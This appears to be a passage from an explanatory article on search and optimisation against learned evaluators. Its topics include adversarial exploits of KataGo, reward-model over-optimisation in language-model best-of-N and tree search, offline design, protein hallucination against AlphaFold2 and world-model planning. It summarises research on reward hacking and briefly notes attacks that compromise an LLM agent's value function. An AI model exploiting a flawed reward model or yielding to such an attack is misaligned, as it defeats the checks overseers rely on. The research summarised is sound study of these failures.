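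The "gift" attack is a separate exploit that doesn't involve a ring. Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier whole-board position. The adversary sets up a position where KataGo offers two stones and then needs to recapture one. The recapture is illegal because it would repeat an earlier position, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. Tseng and colleagues find KataGo's gift strange because the network has an input that marks moves forbidden by this rule, and KataGo would gain nothing from the exchange even if the recapture were legal. Training this adversary took 6% as much compute as training KataGo. The gift attack weakens faster than the cyclic attacks as KataGo searches more. Wu added examples of it to KataGo's training in February 2024.

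For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues simulated an arms race over nine rounds of training. In each round they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then retrained the adversary against the improved KataGo. While KataGo was training, 18% of its games were against the adversary and the rest were against itself, to preserve its general strength. With 256 visits per move, each version soon won over 95% of its games against the adversary it was training on, and with a modest search it usually beat all the earlier adversaries too. But it rarely reached 100%, even though these adversaries play terrible Go.

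The final adversary won 42% of games against the final defender at 65,536 visits, after training with 26% as much compute as the defender. Another adversary, which had seen none of the intermediate versions, used less than 5% of the defender's training compute and won 81% of games at 512 visits. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so testing with that adversary alone would have made the program look nearly safe with a moderate search. As with image classifiers, a low success rate may only mean that the attack was poor. Three of the intermediate defenders had looked fairly robust against the adversaries trained to beat them, but the final adversary beat those defenders too. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training.

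The results look better for the defence when we compare compute. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training the defenders. Defending against a known attack takes little compute, but each new version of the ring seems to need its own examples. The versions differ in the size and position of the ring and in the shape of the stones inside it, and people find them all about equally easy to defend against.

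KataGo and the other vulnerable programs with public designs used convolutional networks, in which each layer combines information mainly from neighbouring points. Wu's explanation suggests that such a network might learn a local way to judge groups that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, in which every part of the board can exchange information directly with every other part. They estimate that it plays at the level of top humans with 32,768 visits per move, and it won two of three games against professionals.

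The transformer was still vulnerable. An adversary retrained against it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits, and even the original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% at 512 visits. The transformer also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11. It had received less than 4% as much training as the KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked, so a larger or better-trained transformer might do better. But the result shows that this weakness is not limited to convolutional networks.

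Combining convolutional and transformer layers may reduce the problem. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network that alternates between the two. It raised the win rate against a set of KataGo opponents from 53.6% to 60.9% on the full-sized board. Tseng and colleagues report that it was also more robust on a set of cyclic positions than a convolutional network of similar size, although it still got some wrong.

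### Is self-play to blame?

The network design is not the sole cause, and Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that plays only against itself always faces an opponent with the same strength and blind spots. If neither side can attack a ring effectively, misjudging one doesn't lose games, and training does little to make the program explore such positions. The program can end up with a way of judging groups that works in all its own games but fails badly in others.

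This would explain why programs from different developers share the weakness, and why their strength did not protect them. In theory, idealised self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but real training covers only a tiny part of the game. The transformer experiment does not test the hypothesis directly, because that program also learned by self-play. The cause could also be how neural networks learn in general. Adversarial training partly supports this explanation, since the defended programs saw many rings and still failed on slightly different ones.

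A direct test would be to train an equally strong program by another method and attack it in the same way. Tseng and colleagues recommend trying methods that train a population of players to look for weaknesses in one another, as well as defences that update the program while an adversary is learning to beat it.

### KataGo in 2026

In the Go Magic interview, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the cyclic positions it used to get wrong, but that as a research problem the weakness is "still unsolved". Rings can differ in their liberties, their eyes, and the number of other groups fighting them, and the combinations are too numerous to cover with examples. (The interviewer describes the original research as a year or two old, so the conversation may have taken place well before March 2026.)

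KataGo has since adopted a new network design, the transformer. According to its public training log, the first official release to support transformers came out on 29 July 2026. On 25 August the developers uploaded the first transformers to the main training run and prepared to use them for self-play. They described them as stronger and more efficient than all earlier models, and a transformer now has the top rating. In September the developers added that training problems were probably still holding the transformers back.

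The log includes no tests of the new networks against adversaries. The earlier experiment suggests that using a transformer will not remove the weakness by itself, but KataGo's transformers are being trained in a run that has included cyclic positions since 2022, and the experimental transformer did not have that training. The new networks' excellent ratings are not evidence that they can resist adversaries, because the ratings come from games against other KataGo networks, and the networks that lost to the adversaries also had excellent ratings.

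Ke Jie, a Chinese professional with eight world titles who lost 0–3 to AlphaGo in 2017, discussed the exploit in a livestream reported by 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (20 August 2026). He said that people can now beat the best programs by "playing dumb", making messy moves that the program follows passively until it loses, even when it starts with a nine-stone advantage. He credited research in which very weak programs played against strong ones. His account closely matches what Wang and colleagues reported, including the nine stones. But the post describes no specific game, so it is not evidence about KataGo's new transformers.

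A month earlier, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, had beaten KataGo 2–1 in a match that seems unrelated to the exploit. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), citing the Korean news agency Yonhap, reports that Shin received a two-stone handicap in each game. Shin had five hours for the deciding game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) puts the handicap at about 17 points and adds that KataGo could not calculate during Shin's turns.

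Shin reportedly won by protecting that lead. In the second game, he played a long, complicated opening that filled much of the board, which left KataGo less room to catch up, and he won by 4.5 points. The deciding game was a quiet contest over territory, which Shin won by 11.5 points. Neither account describes a cyclic attack. The match is therefore some evidence of how large KataGo's advantage over the best human is in ordinary play, but not of how it would do against a trained adversary.

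## What happens when language models search against a learned verifier?

In the Go experiments, an opponent steered the program towards positions it misjudged. A language model searching for a good answer has no opponent, but its search can still find answers that its evaluator scores too highly. The evaluator is usually a second network, called a verifier or reward model, that takes a question and an answer and returns a score.

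### Where the verifier enters the search

A language model writes an answer in small pieces of text called tokens, and usually picks them with some randomness, so it can give many different answers to one question. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes methods that choose among finished answers from methods that score unfinished ones to decide which to continue. If the verifier overrates a finished answer, the search may choose it over a better one. Overrating an unfinished answer may also make the search abandon better answers before the model has written them.

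To score unfinished answers, a search can use a process reward model (PRM), which gives a score to each step of the reasoning, often a paragraph. Ideally, the score is the probability that the solution so far can still lead to the right answer. Three common searches use a PRM in different ways:

- *Best-of-N.* The PRM scores the steps of N finished solutions, and the program returns the solution with the best last, average or lowest score.
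- *Step-level beam search.* The language model proposes several next steps for each of a fixed number of partial solutions, called the beam, and the PRM's scores decide which results stay in it. With a width of one, this is greedy search.
- *Tree search.* The program keeps a tree of partial solutions and can return to earlier branches. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, use a version of Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) in which the language model completes the solution from each new step. The PRM scores the completed solution, and the program averages these scores along the path.

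### More selection, then worse answers

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made an early, careful measurement of how selection affects the true quality of answers. Because human judgements are expensive, they replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model that compared pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict the gold model's choices. They then used a proxy to select answers and the gold model to score the selected answers.

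As selection increased, the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-N, it closely followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the measure introduced earlier of how far selection moves the outputs from the model's ordinary ones. The constant $\alpha$ reflects the initial benefit of selection, and $\beta$ reflects how quickly the proxy's errors take over. Quality peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and is back at its starting level at twice that distance, which means four times the divergence. The divergence grows only with the logarithm of N, so the decline is slow. If quality peaked at 100 samples, for example, the formula would predict a return to the starting level at about five million. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using searches of up to 1,000 samples, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

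Training the language model with reinforcement learning to produce high-scoring answers also made the gold score rise and then fall. Larger proxies and more training data gave better results, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from selection and over-optimised by about the same amount.

The decline shows that the errors were not both independent and normally distributed. If they had been, a higher score would always have meant a better answer on average. But the gold model is also a neural network, so the experiment can't show how often people would have disagreed with it.

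*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* examines how the peak depends on the amount of training data. It uses a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 answers per question. In its theoretical model, the improvement in true quality can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true quality, $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons in the training data, and $p$ is the share of all responses that could answer a given question. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further selection cannot raise the limit and risks over-optimisation. More data raises the limit very slowly, by 37% when $p=1$ and $M$ grows from 600 to 300,000. In the experiments, the peak grew roughly with $\sqrt{\ln M}$ over this range, although $\ln M$ fitted about as well for the smallest proxy.

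*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) reports that accuracy also fell on real tasks in large best-of-N searches, while the reward model's scores for the selected answers kept rising. A more constrained search guided by the reward model's gradient was less prone to this. Gui and colleagues found few such failures in public data, so the decline is not universal.

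### Tree search against best-of-N

A tree search relies more heavily on the verifier, because the scores also decide what the language model writes next. Cinquin and colleagues compared several searches on 23 sets of mathematics questions, using one language model with 7 billion parameters and the PRM designed for it:

| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 8, by the PRM's last score | 72.7% | 82 million |
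| Most common answer among 8, no PRM | 71.4% | 82 million |
| Greedy search, 6 options per step | 71.6% | 56 million |
| Greedy search, 20 options per step | 71.2% | 187 million |
| Beam search, width 4 | 71.9% | 210 million |
| MCTS | 71.2% | 894 million |
| Best-first search | 46.0% | 652 million |

Beam search and MCTS were not significantly less accurate than best-of-8, but beam search generated about 2.6 times as many tokens and MCTS about 11 times as many. Best-first search, which always extends the highest-scoring partial solution anywhere in the tree, reached a finished answer only about half the time.

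MCTS's average is much lower because of one set of multiple-choice science questions, on which it scored 31.7%, compared with 74.0% for best-of-8. Without that set, the averages are 73.0% for MCTS and 72.6% for best-of-8. MCTS also solved 15 of 60 problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition, while best-of-8 solved nine. That difference could be chance, but the study is stronger evidence that tree search uses too much compute than that it gives worse answers.

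At least one of the eight solutions was right 79.8% of the time, so the PRM often failed to pick a correct solution that was available. Its scores were also less reliable earlier in a solution, with a correlation with the correctness of the final answer of about 0.5 near the end and 0.37 ten steps earlier. MCTS may have held up fairly well because it used only the scores of finished solutions. The correlation was lower on types of question that the PRM had not trained on.

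### One overrated step is enough

Joo and Klabjan analyse how such errors mislead a step-by-step search. They call a partial solution viable if some continuation reaches the right answer. Any other partial solution is a dead end. In their model, the PRM's score for a partial solution $\tau$ after $t$ steps is

$$\hat V(\tau)=V(\tau)+\beta_t(\tau)+\varepsilon_t(\tau).$$

$V$ is the true value of the partial solution. The bias $\beta_t$ is a fixed error of limited size, and the noise $\varepsilon_t$ is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_t$. The limit on the bias and $\sigma_t$ never increase from one step to the next, because solutions are easier to judge near the end.

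Greedy search fails when a dead end outscores every viable candidate. Suppose there are $N^\star$ viable candidates and $N^-$ dead ends, and let $\Gamma$ be the largest lead of any viable candidate over any dead end before noise. For any cutoff $\lambda$, the search is certain to fail if two things happen together:

1. The noise on every viable candidate is below $\lambda$.
2. The noise on at least one dead end is above $\Gamma+\lambda$, which is enough to make up the largest lead and still win.

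The noise is independent, so the probabilities multiply:

$$P(\text{failure})\ \ge\ \Phi\!\left(\frac{\lambda}{\sigma_t}\right)^{N^\star}\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Gamma+\lambda}{\sigma_t}\right)^{N^-}\right].$$

$\Phi$ is again the probability that a standard normal number falls below a given value. The result holds for every $\lambda$, so the strongest version uses the value that makes the right-hand side largest. With a single viable candidate that has the same lead over every dead end, the chance of failure at one step is at least:

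| Dead ends | Lead of two standard deviations | Lead of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.5% | 22% |
| 15 | 20% | 49% |
| 63 | 39% | 72% |

Doubling the noise has the same effect as halving the lead, which is the difference between the two columns.

The table exaggerates the danger of proposing more steps, because some of the extra steps would be viable. If each step has a 10% chance of being viable, a set of 16 contains at least one viable step 81% of the time, and a set of 64 almost always does. Proposing more steps therefore makes it more likely that a viable one is available, but also gives the PRM more dead ends to overrate.

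The risk also grows with depth, because greedy search cannot recover once it has chosen a dead end. If each step has at least a 6.5% chance of failing, the search has at most a 51% chance of still being on a viable path after ten steps.

Keeping several partial solutions helps, because a beam of width $w$ fails only if $w$ dead ends outscore every viable candidate at the same step. With 15 dead ends and a lead of two standard deviations, a beam of four lowers the guaranteed minimum chance of failure from 20% to 5%. But this calculation treats the errors as independent, so the protection is weaker when the beam fills with near-copies of one mistaken step.

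### Keeping steps that differ

Joo and Klabjan's remedy, maximin search, keeps steps that score well but differ from one another. It assumes that the PRM makes similar errors on similar text. The program gives each pair of candidates a similarity $K_{ij}$, which is 1 for identical candidates and smaller for less similar ones, based on the PRM's internal representations. From the candidates' scores $s_i$, it then looks for the set $S$ of a fixed size that maximises

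$$\sum_{i\in S}s_i-B\sqrt{\sum_{i,j\in S}K_{ij}}.$$

It subtracts the largest total error that the set could have under the assumption, where $B$ limits how large and uneven the errors can be. The method is named for maximising this worst case.

Suppose two nearly identical steps score 0.90 and 0.88, an unrelated step scores 0.70, and $B$ is 0.5. Ordinary beam search with a width of two keeps the near-copies. Their scores total 1.78, but the penalty for two copies is $0.5\sqrt4=1$, which leaves 0.78. The steps scoring 0.90 and 0.70 total 1.60, and their penalty is $0.5\sqrt2\approx0.71$, which leaves 0.89, so maximin search keeps that pair.

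Joo and Klabjan tested the method with two small language models on four sets of mathematics questions, with budgets of 16 and 64 solutions. It was best or tied for best in 14 of the 16 combinations and added only 0.27% to the running time at the smaller budget. They report average relative gains of 17 to 35% over ordinary PRM-guided beam search. These averages depend heavily on AIME, where each set had only 30 questions and success rates were so low that a rise of a few percentage points, such as from 4.4% to 8.9%, is a relative gain of about 100%.

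The published results table also gives smaller averages, from 3% to 28% depending on the language model and budget. On the two larger test sets, the change in accuracy ranged from −0.2 to +4.4 percentage points. The method therefore seems to improve accuracy modestly with very little extra computation, though the headline percentages make the improvement look larger.

Maximin search was also less sensitive to extra noise in the PRM's scores. In a test on only 100 questions, Joo and Klabjan added normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the scores, and accuracy fell by 12.7% in relative terms for ordinary beam search and by 1.4% for maximin search.

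### The same beam with two scorers

Dalal and colleagues show how much the result depends on the scorer. They ran beam search with three language models on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. In one version, the score was the language model's own perplexity, a measure of how surprising it finds the text, with lower values counting as better. In the other, a PRM gave the scores. With a beam of width $k$, each partial solution received $k$ possible next steps, so the scorer had to rank $k^2$ candidates. Widening the beam from one to four changed accuracy by these amounts:

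| Language model | With perplexity | With the PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | +0.1 points | +3.4 points |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | −5.4 points | +6.2 points |
| Mistral, 7 billion | −3.9 points | +8.9 points |

The individual figures are rough, with standard errors of 1.3 to 3.7 points at width four, but the PRM gave clearly better results than perplexity in all three models. Dalal and colleagues also examined 25 questions where the wider perplexity-guided beam turned a right answer into a wrong one, and found that the wrong answer consistently had the better score. In one biology question, the search dropped the correct path because its score was 0.009 lower. The top two candidates' scores were less than 0.1 apart in 44% of the biology selections.

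Dalal and colleagues' formula for the largest useful number of candidates, given earlier, fits this pattern. A beam of width four has 16 candidates, so the right step needs a lead of about 2.3 times the noise. They did not measure either quantity, so the experiment supports the general idea but doesn't test the formula's numbers. With the PRM, all three models did best at width four, although Mistral's accuracy dipped from 50.8% at width two to 47.9% at width three, a difference within the margin of error. Wider beams required too much computation to test, so the experiment can't show where PRM-guided search would start to lose accuracy.

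These results are consistent with those of Cinquin and colleagues. Dalal and colleagues compared beam search with a single answer, while Cinquin and colleagues compared it with the best of eight finished answers, a harder test. Joo and Klabjan's results include both comparisons. On a standard set of 500 mathematics questions, with one of their language models and the larger budget, beam search guided by the model's own probabilities scored 53.0%. Best-of-64 with the PRM scored 65.8%, PRM-guided beam search 66.4% and maximin search 70.2%. The PRM helped a lot, but using it at every step added little until the search also kept varied steps.

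The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites experiments in which complex tree searches beat simpler ranking only when the reward model was at least 90% accurate. That threshold applies to those experiments, but it fits the general pattern that intermediate scores have to be very good before they add much to a choice among finished answers.

### Going back on a bad step

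Beam search never returns to a step it has discarded. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, study a search that can go back. It aims to sample good answers in the right proportions rather than to find the highest score.

The paper first shows how small errors build up without backtracking. Suppose a program writes a string using the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, and every string without a *c* is equally acceptable. The verifier is accurate except that it overrates strings ending in *a* by 10%. A program that chooses each letter in proportion to the scores picks *a* about 52% of the time instead of 50%. After 400 letters, the string typically contains about 210 *a*'s instead of 200. This shift of about one standard deviation makes the overall mix of strings clearly wrong, although each error was small.

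Their method, VGB, treats writing as a random walk on the tree of partial answers. Each move works as follows:

1. With probability one half, the program stays where it is. This prevents the walk from getting stuck in a regular cycle.
2. Otherwise, it either adds a step or deletes the latest one.
3. The weight for adding a particular step is the language model's probability for that step multiplied by the verifier's score for the result.
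4. The weight for deleting the latest step is the verifier's score for the current partial answer.

When all the continuations of a partial answer score badly, the search is likely to delete the last step. A verifier that detects a mistake one step late can therefore still help, even though it would be useless for choosing that step.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if the program can check finished answers exactly, VGB produces them in almost exactly the right proportions, even when every intermediate score is off by a constant factor. This takes a number of moves that grows at most about as fast as the cube of the answer's length. If the final check is also imperfect, they prove only that most good answers do not become much less likely than they should be.

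Rohatgi and colleagues ran only small experiments. In a task of completing strings of matching brackets, no standard method beat VGB on both accuracy and variety. When a language model with half a billion parameters wrote tests for a Python function, VGB matched the correct distribution of lengths better than a search without backtracking, but not the distribution of types. VGB usually needed more computation, and it was not tested on difficult mathematical reasoning.

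### Verifiers in training and in agents

VGB's strongest guarantee depends on an exact final check, which is possible for some tasks. A program can compare a mathematical answer with a known solution during training, or run code on test cases. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey, describes a program-repair system that trains two reward models on the results of running code, and concludes that varied, checkable signals are more reliable than a single learned critic. Such checks can also fail, since code can pass its tests and still be wrong, but they don't depend on how a network scores unfamiliar text.

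The Chinese company DeepSeek chose this kind of check when it trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of its reasoning model R1. It used fixed rules to reward correct answers and the right format, and avoided neural reward models because they might be exploited in large-scale training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also describes two approaches that the company tried and dropped, one of which was PRMs. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises the reasons for dropping them: small steps in general reasoning are hard to define, intermediate steps are hard to judge, and the PRM is expensive to keep retraining as the language model learns to exploit it.

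The other approach was MCTS in the style of AlphaZero. DeepSeek had the model mark its reasoning steps, searched over them with a value model, trained both models on the results, and repeated the process. But text has exponentially more possibilities than chess, and the value model that guided every step was hard to train. DeepSeek could not get the repeated improvement that AlphaZero achieved through self-play.

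*DeepSeek-R1* says that PRMs are good at ranking finished answers and can assist a guided search, and that MCTS can improve answers when it has a value model that is already trained. Its objections concern the compute these methods need and the difficulty of using them in large-scale training, where the language model keeps changing in response to the scores. The company's decision therefore does not show that verifier-guided search fails in general, although it is sometimes taken as evidence of that.

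Language-model agents, which carry out tasks such as shopping on a website, can also use a value function to choose among possible actions. *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on web tasks and found that tree search can make an agent less robust if an attacker compromises the value function. The paper also found that adding an evaluator the attacker has not compromised can make an agent safer.

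## What happens when a design or plan is optimised against a learned model?

The searches in the last section mostly chose among answers that a language model was likely to write. An optimiser that directly adjusts an image's pixels or a robot's limbs has no such limit unless the programmer adds one.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, gave an early demonstration with image classifiers. Their program kept the highest-scoring image found so far for each class. It repeatedly picked one of these images, changed it at random, and replaced the stored image for any class in which the new version scored higher. The search didn't need gradients. With a network for handwritten digits, fewer than 50 generations produced images that the network labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence, although they looked nothing like digits to people.

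A network trained on ImageNet was harder to fool when the program changed single pixels. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was 21.6%. When the program instead evolved small formulas that draw regular patterns, the median reached 88.1% after 5,000 generations, about the same as for natural photographs. The method could have produced recognisable pictures, since people had bred some using the same kind of formula, but the score rewarded only features that distinguish one class from the others. The evolved "baseball", for example, was red stitching on a white background.

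Nguyen and colleagues then added the fooling images to the training data as an extra class. The digit network was still easy to fool after 15 rounds. The ImageNet network's median confidence in newly evolved images fell to 11.7%, but it had partly learned to recognise the drawing method, since it also put 45 of 70 recognisable pattern images in the extra class. Even against the average of three networks of different designs, evolution found images with at least 90% confidence for 231 classes.

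### Designing from old measurements

Engineers who want a better molecule or robot often have records of past designs but can't afford to test many new ones. In offline model-based optimisation, they fit a network $\hat f$ to the measured designs and then improve a design $x$ by climbing the predicted score:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\eta\,\nabla_x\hat f(x_t),$$

where $\eta$ sets the step size. Nobody tests a design until the search is over. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, explain that valid designs often occupy only a thin slice of the possible inputs, and that any overestimate outside this slice draws the search towards it.

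An invented example shows the steps. A design has two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and its true value is $x_1-x_2^2$. In every past design $x_2$ is 0, and the best past design also has $x_1=0$. Suppose the model is $\hat f=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. Training correctly sets $w_1$ to 1. But it never changes $w_2$, because $x_2$ is always 0 in the data, so $w_2$ keeps its random starting value, say 0.5. The model fits every past design perfectly. Climbing from the best one with $\eta=0.1$ gives:

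| Steps | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Predicted value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 40 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| 50 | 5 | 2.5 | 6.25 | −1.25 |

Testing the model on more past designs would not reveal the error, because $x_2$ is 0 in those too. Restricting the search to the range of past designs would prevent the failure, but it would also rule out the improvement, since raising $x_1$ to 5 with $x_2$ at 0 would have given a true value of 5.

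### Conservative models and ensembles

Trabucco and colleagues train the model to give lower scores to the designs that its own optimiser finds. If $x_T$ is the design that $T$ steps of climbing produce from a past design $x$ with measured value $y$, the training loss is

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(x)-y)^2\big]+\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\hat f(x_T)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\hat f(x)\big]\Big).$$

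The first term fits the measurements. The second lowers the scores of optimised designs. It also raises the scores of past designs, so that training doesn't simply lower every score. In the example, with 50 steps, the second term is $5\alpha(w_1^2+w_2^2)$. It pushes both weights towards zero, but the first term counteracts this only for $w_1$, so the search then moves mainly along $x_1$.

The conservative method resembles adversarial training, in which an attacked picture keeps its correct label. But nobody knows the true value of a newly optimised design, so the method may also lower the score of a good one.

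Trabucco and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions and with a large enough $\alpha$, the average score of the optimised designs is no higher than their average true value. This result covers only designs that the search can reach in the number of steps used in training, so the final search has to stop within that number. The method needs 50 steps of climbing for each training step, and if $\alpha$ is too large, the search never moves away from the training data.

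A simpler remedy is to train several networks from different random starts and maximise the lowest of their predictions. In the example, each network would have its own random $w_2$. If the signs differ, moving $x_2$ in either direction lowers the lowest prediction, so the search leaves $x_2$ alone. With five networks, all the signs agree only one time in 16. The protection is weaker when designs have more unmeasured dimensions. With five or more such dimensions, some combination of changes will almost always raise all five predictions. The designers also have to train and run five networks instead of one.

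Trabucco, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Design-Bench*, compared these methods on eight tasks. Each method proposed 128 designs, and its score was the true value of the best one, averaged over eight runs. Five of the tasks show the range of results (scores are comparable only within a row):

| Task | Best past design | Plain climbing | Lowest of five networks | Conservative model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
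| Four-legged robot "Ant" | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.479 | 0.944 |
| Four-legged robot "D'Kitty" | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.889 | 0.949 |
| Drug-like molecule | 0.605 | 0.307 | 0.653 | 0.633 |
| Short DNA sequence | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.984 | 0.973 |
| Superconductor | 0.400 | 0.518 | 0.506 | 0.439 |

Plain climbing started from the 128 best past designs, and on the Ant task it made the best of them much worse. But it improved on the past designs in four of the eight tasks, and for superconductors it did better than the conservative model. The conservative model was the safest choice, with an average score above the best past design in all eight tasks. The molecule and superconductor results are weaker evidence because their "true" values come from another learned model. The reported scores are also for the best of 128 designs, so they don't show how many were bad.

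### Proteins optimised against a structure predictor

Protein designers can test their optimised inputs in a laboratory. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the network AlphaFold2 predicts the shape from the sequence and gives a confidence score. A designer can start with a random sequence and change it until AlphaFold2 predicts a well-defined structure with high confidence.

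Wicky, Milles and colleagues (2022), in *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*, used this method to design proteins, many of them assemblies of several identical chains. They selected 150 designs with high confidence scores and tried to produce them in bacteria. Almost none were soluble in useful amounts, and none of the few that dissolved passed both checks of their structure. They suspected that the search had overfitted to AlphaFold2 and produced "adversarial sequences". In support of this, a different structure predictor, an updated RoseTTAFold, didn't confidently predict the intended structure for most of the designs.

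To rescue the designs, the team used ProteinMPNN, a network that Dauparas, Anishchenko and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Robust deep learning based protein sequence design using ProteinMPNN*. It takes a protein's backbone, the path of the chain in space, and proposes a sequence that should fold into it. The repair had three steps:

1. The designers kept the backbones from the AlphaFold2 search and discarded the sequences.
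2. ProteinMPNN generated 24 to 48 new sequences for each backbone.
3. AlphaFold2 checked the new sequences. This took dozens of evaluations per backbone instead of the hundreds in the original search, which left less opportunity to select its errors.

Of 96 redesigned proteins, 71 were produced in large amounts, and at least 21 had the right number of chains in the most precise test. The median soluble yield rose from 9 to 247 milligrams per litre. Seven crystal structures closely matched the designs, so the original search had found workable shapes with bad sequences. The redesigned proteins also had to pass a stricter confidence filter, but the filter is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

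Even without such a search, high confidence is only a moderate guide to whether a design will succeed. Garcia, Dixit and Rocklin (2026), in *Evaluating zero‐shot prediction of monomeric protein design success*, collected 614 proteins that earlier researchers had designed without these networks. Depending on the confidence measure, a successful design outscored a failed one 60 to 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Mild selection against a predictor still helps, since keeping the half with the highest confidence raised the success rate from 39% to 57%.

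Designers now apply much more selection and often succeed, because they combine selection with other checks. BindCraft designs binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target. It follows gradients through AlphaFold2, redesigns the parts of the sequence away from the binding surface, and filters the results with a version of AlphaFold2 that has never trained on protein complexes, according to *Ovo, an open-source ecosystem for de novo protein design*. *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* cites success rates of 10 to 100%, depending on the target, as reported by BindCraft's developers. Older physics-based methods generally achieved less than 1%, according to *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association*.

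Redesigning sequences after the search may no longer be essential. *TorchCraft* (2026) describes a program that follows gradients through AlphaFold3, AlphaFold2's successor. The program found binders in all eight laboratory campaigns, covering seven target proteins, without any redesign. The search itself included safeguards. For small binders, a penalty kept the mix of amino acids close to what ProteinMPNN typically produces, and for antibody fragments, a language model trained on antibodies guided the sequence. *TorchCraft* warns against treating a predictor's pass rate as a laboratory success rate.

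Some targets are still difficult. In *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* (2026), an AI agent guided a search for proteins that bind GM2A, a target for which 30 earlier designs had all failed. Of the 90 designs chosen for testing, 89 could be produced, but only six (6.7%) bound reasonably tightly.

### Planning inside a learned world model

The Atari search described earlier used an exact copy of the game, so only its value estimates could be wrong. A robot often has to plan with a world model, a network that predicts the next state of its surroundings from the current state and an action. The planner looks for actions $a$ that bring the predicted final state $\hat z(a)$ close to the goal. It can do this by gradient descent:

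$$a\leftarrow a-\eta\,\nabla_a\lVert\hat z(a)-z_{\text{goal}}\rVert^2.$$

An optimiser can exploit a learned model's errors. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, cite David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2018 work on world models among the early reports of this. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, measured the effect in a simulated maze, where gradient descent steadily reduced the predicted distance to the goal but not the true distance.

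They tried two ways of retraining the world model. One ran the planner's actions in a simulator and added the true outcomes to the training data. The other was a form of adversarial training, which slightly changed the recorded states and actions in the direction that most increased the prediction error. These are the success rates when the robot could replan along the way:

| Task | Gradient planning | After training on its own plans | After adversarial training | Sampling search |
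|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Two rooms with a wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Pushing a block | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |

Training on the planner's own mistakes helped in only one task, even though it supplied the kind of data that had been missing. Agrawal and colleagues think adversarial training worked because it made predicted cost vary more smoothly with actions, leaving fewer false minima where the planner could get stuck. Adversarial training also needs no simulator, but perturbations that are too large make planning worse.

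*Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) changes the planner instead. Its method, GRASP, optimises the intermediate states of a plan as well as the actions. On its own, this would let the optimiser adjust a state slightly so that the network predicts a convenient but false next state. GRASP therefore blocks the gradient through the states that enter the network and keeps the gradient through the actions.

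The results in the last column of the table come from the cross-entropy method, which doesn't need gradients. In the version that Tian and colleagues tested, it samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, and samples the next 300 from a distribution fitted to those 30. Agrawal and colleagues found almost no gap between predicted and true results for this search in the maze. Tian and colleagues also found no problem in the maze. On the wall task, however, success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. In seven of the 13 combinations of world model, task and planner they tested, the final plan failed on 14 to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

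The main cause on the wall task was an error in the training data. In the pictures, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the recorded positions showed a movement of only one. The world model learned both rates, and the planner exploited the discrepancy with actions that were too large. The usual measure of prediction error looked normal. Tian and colleagues compared several remedies without replanning:

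| Method on the wall task | Success of the plan |
|---|---|
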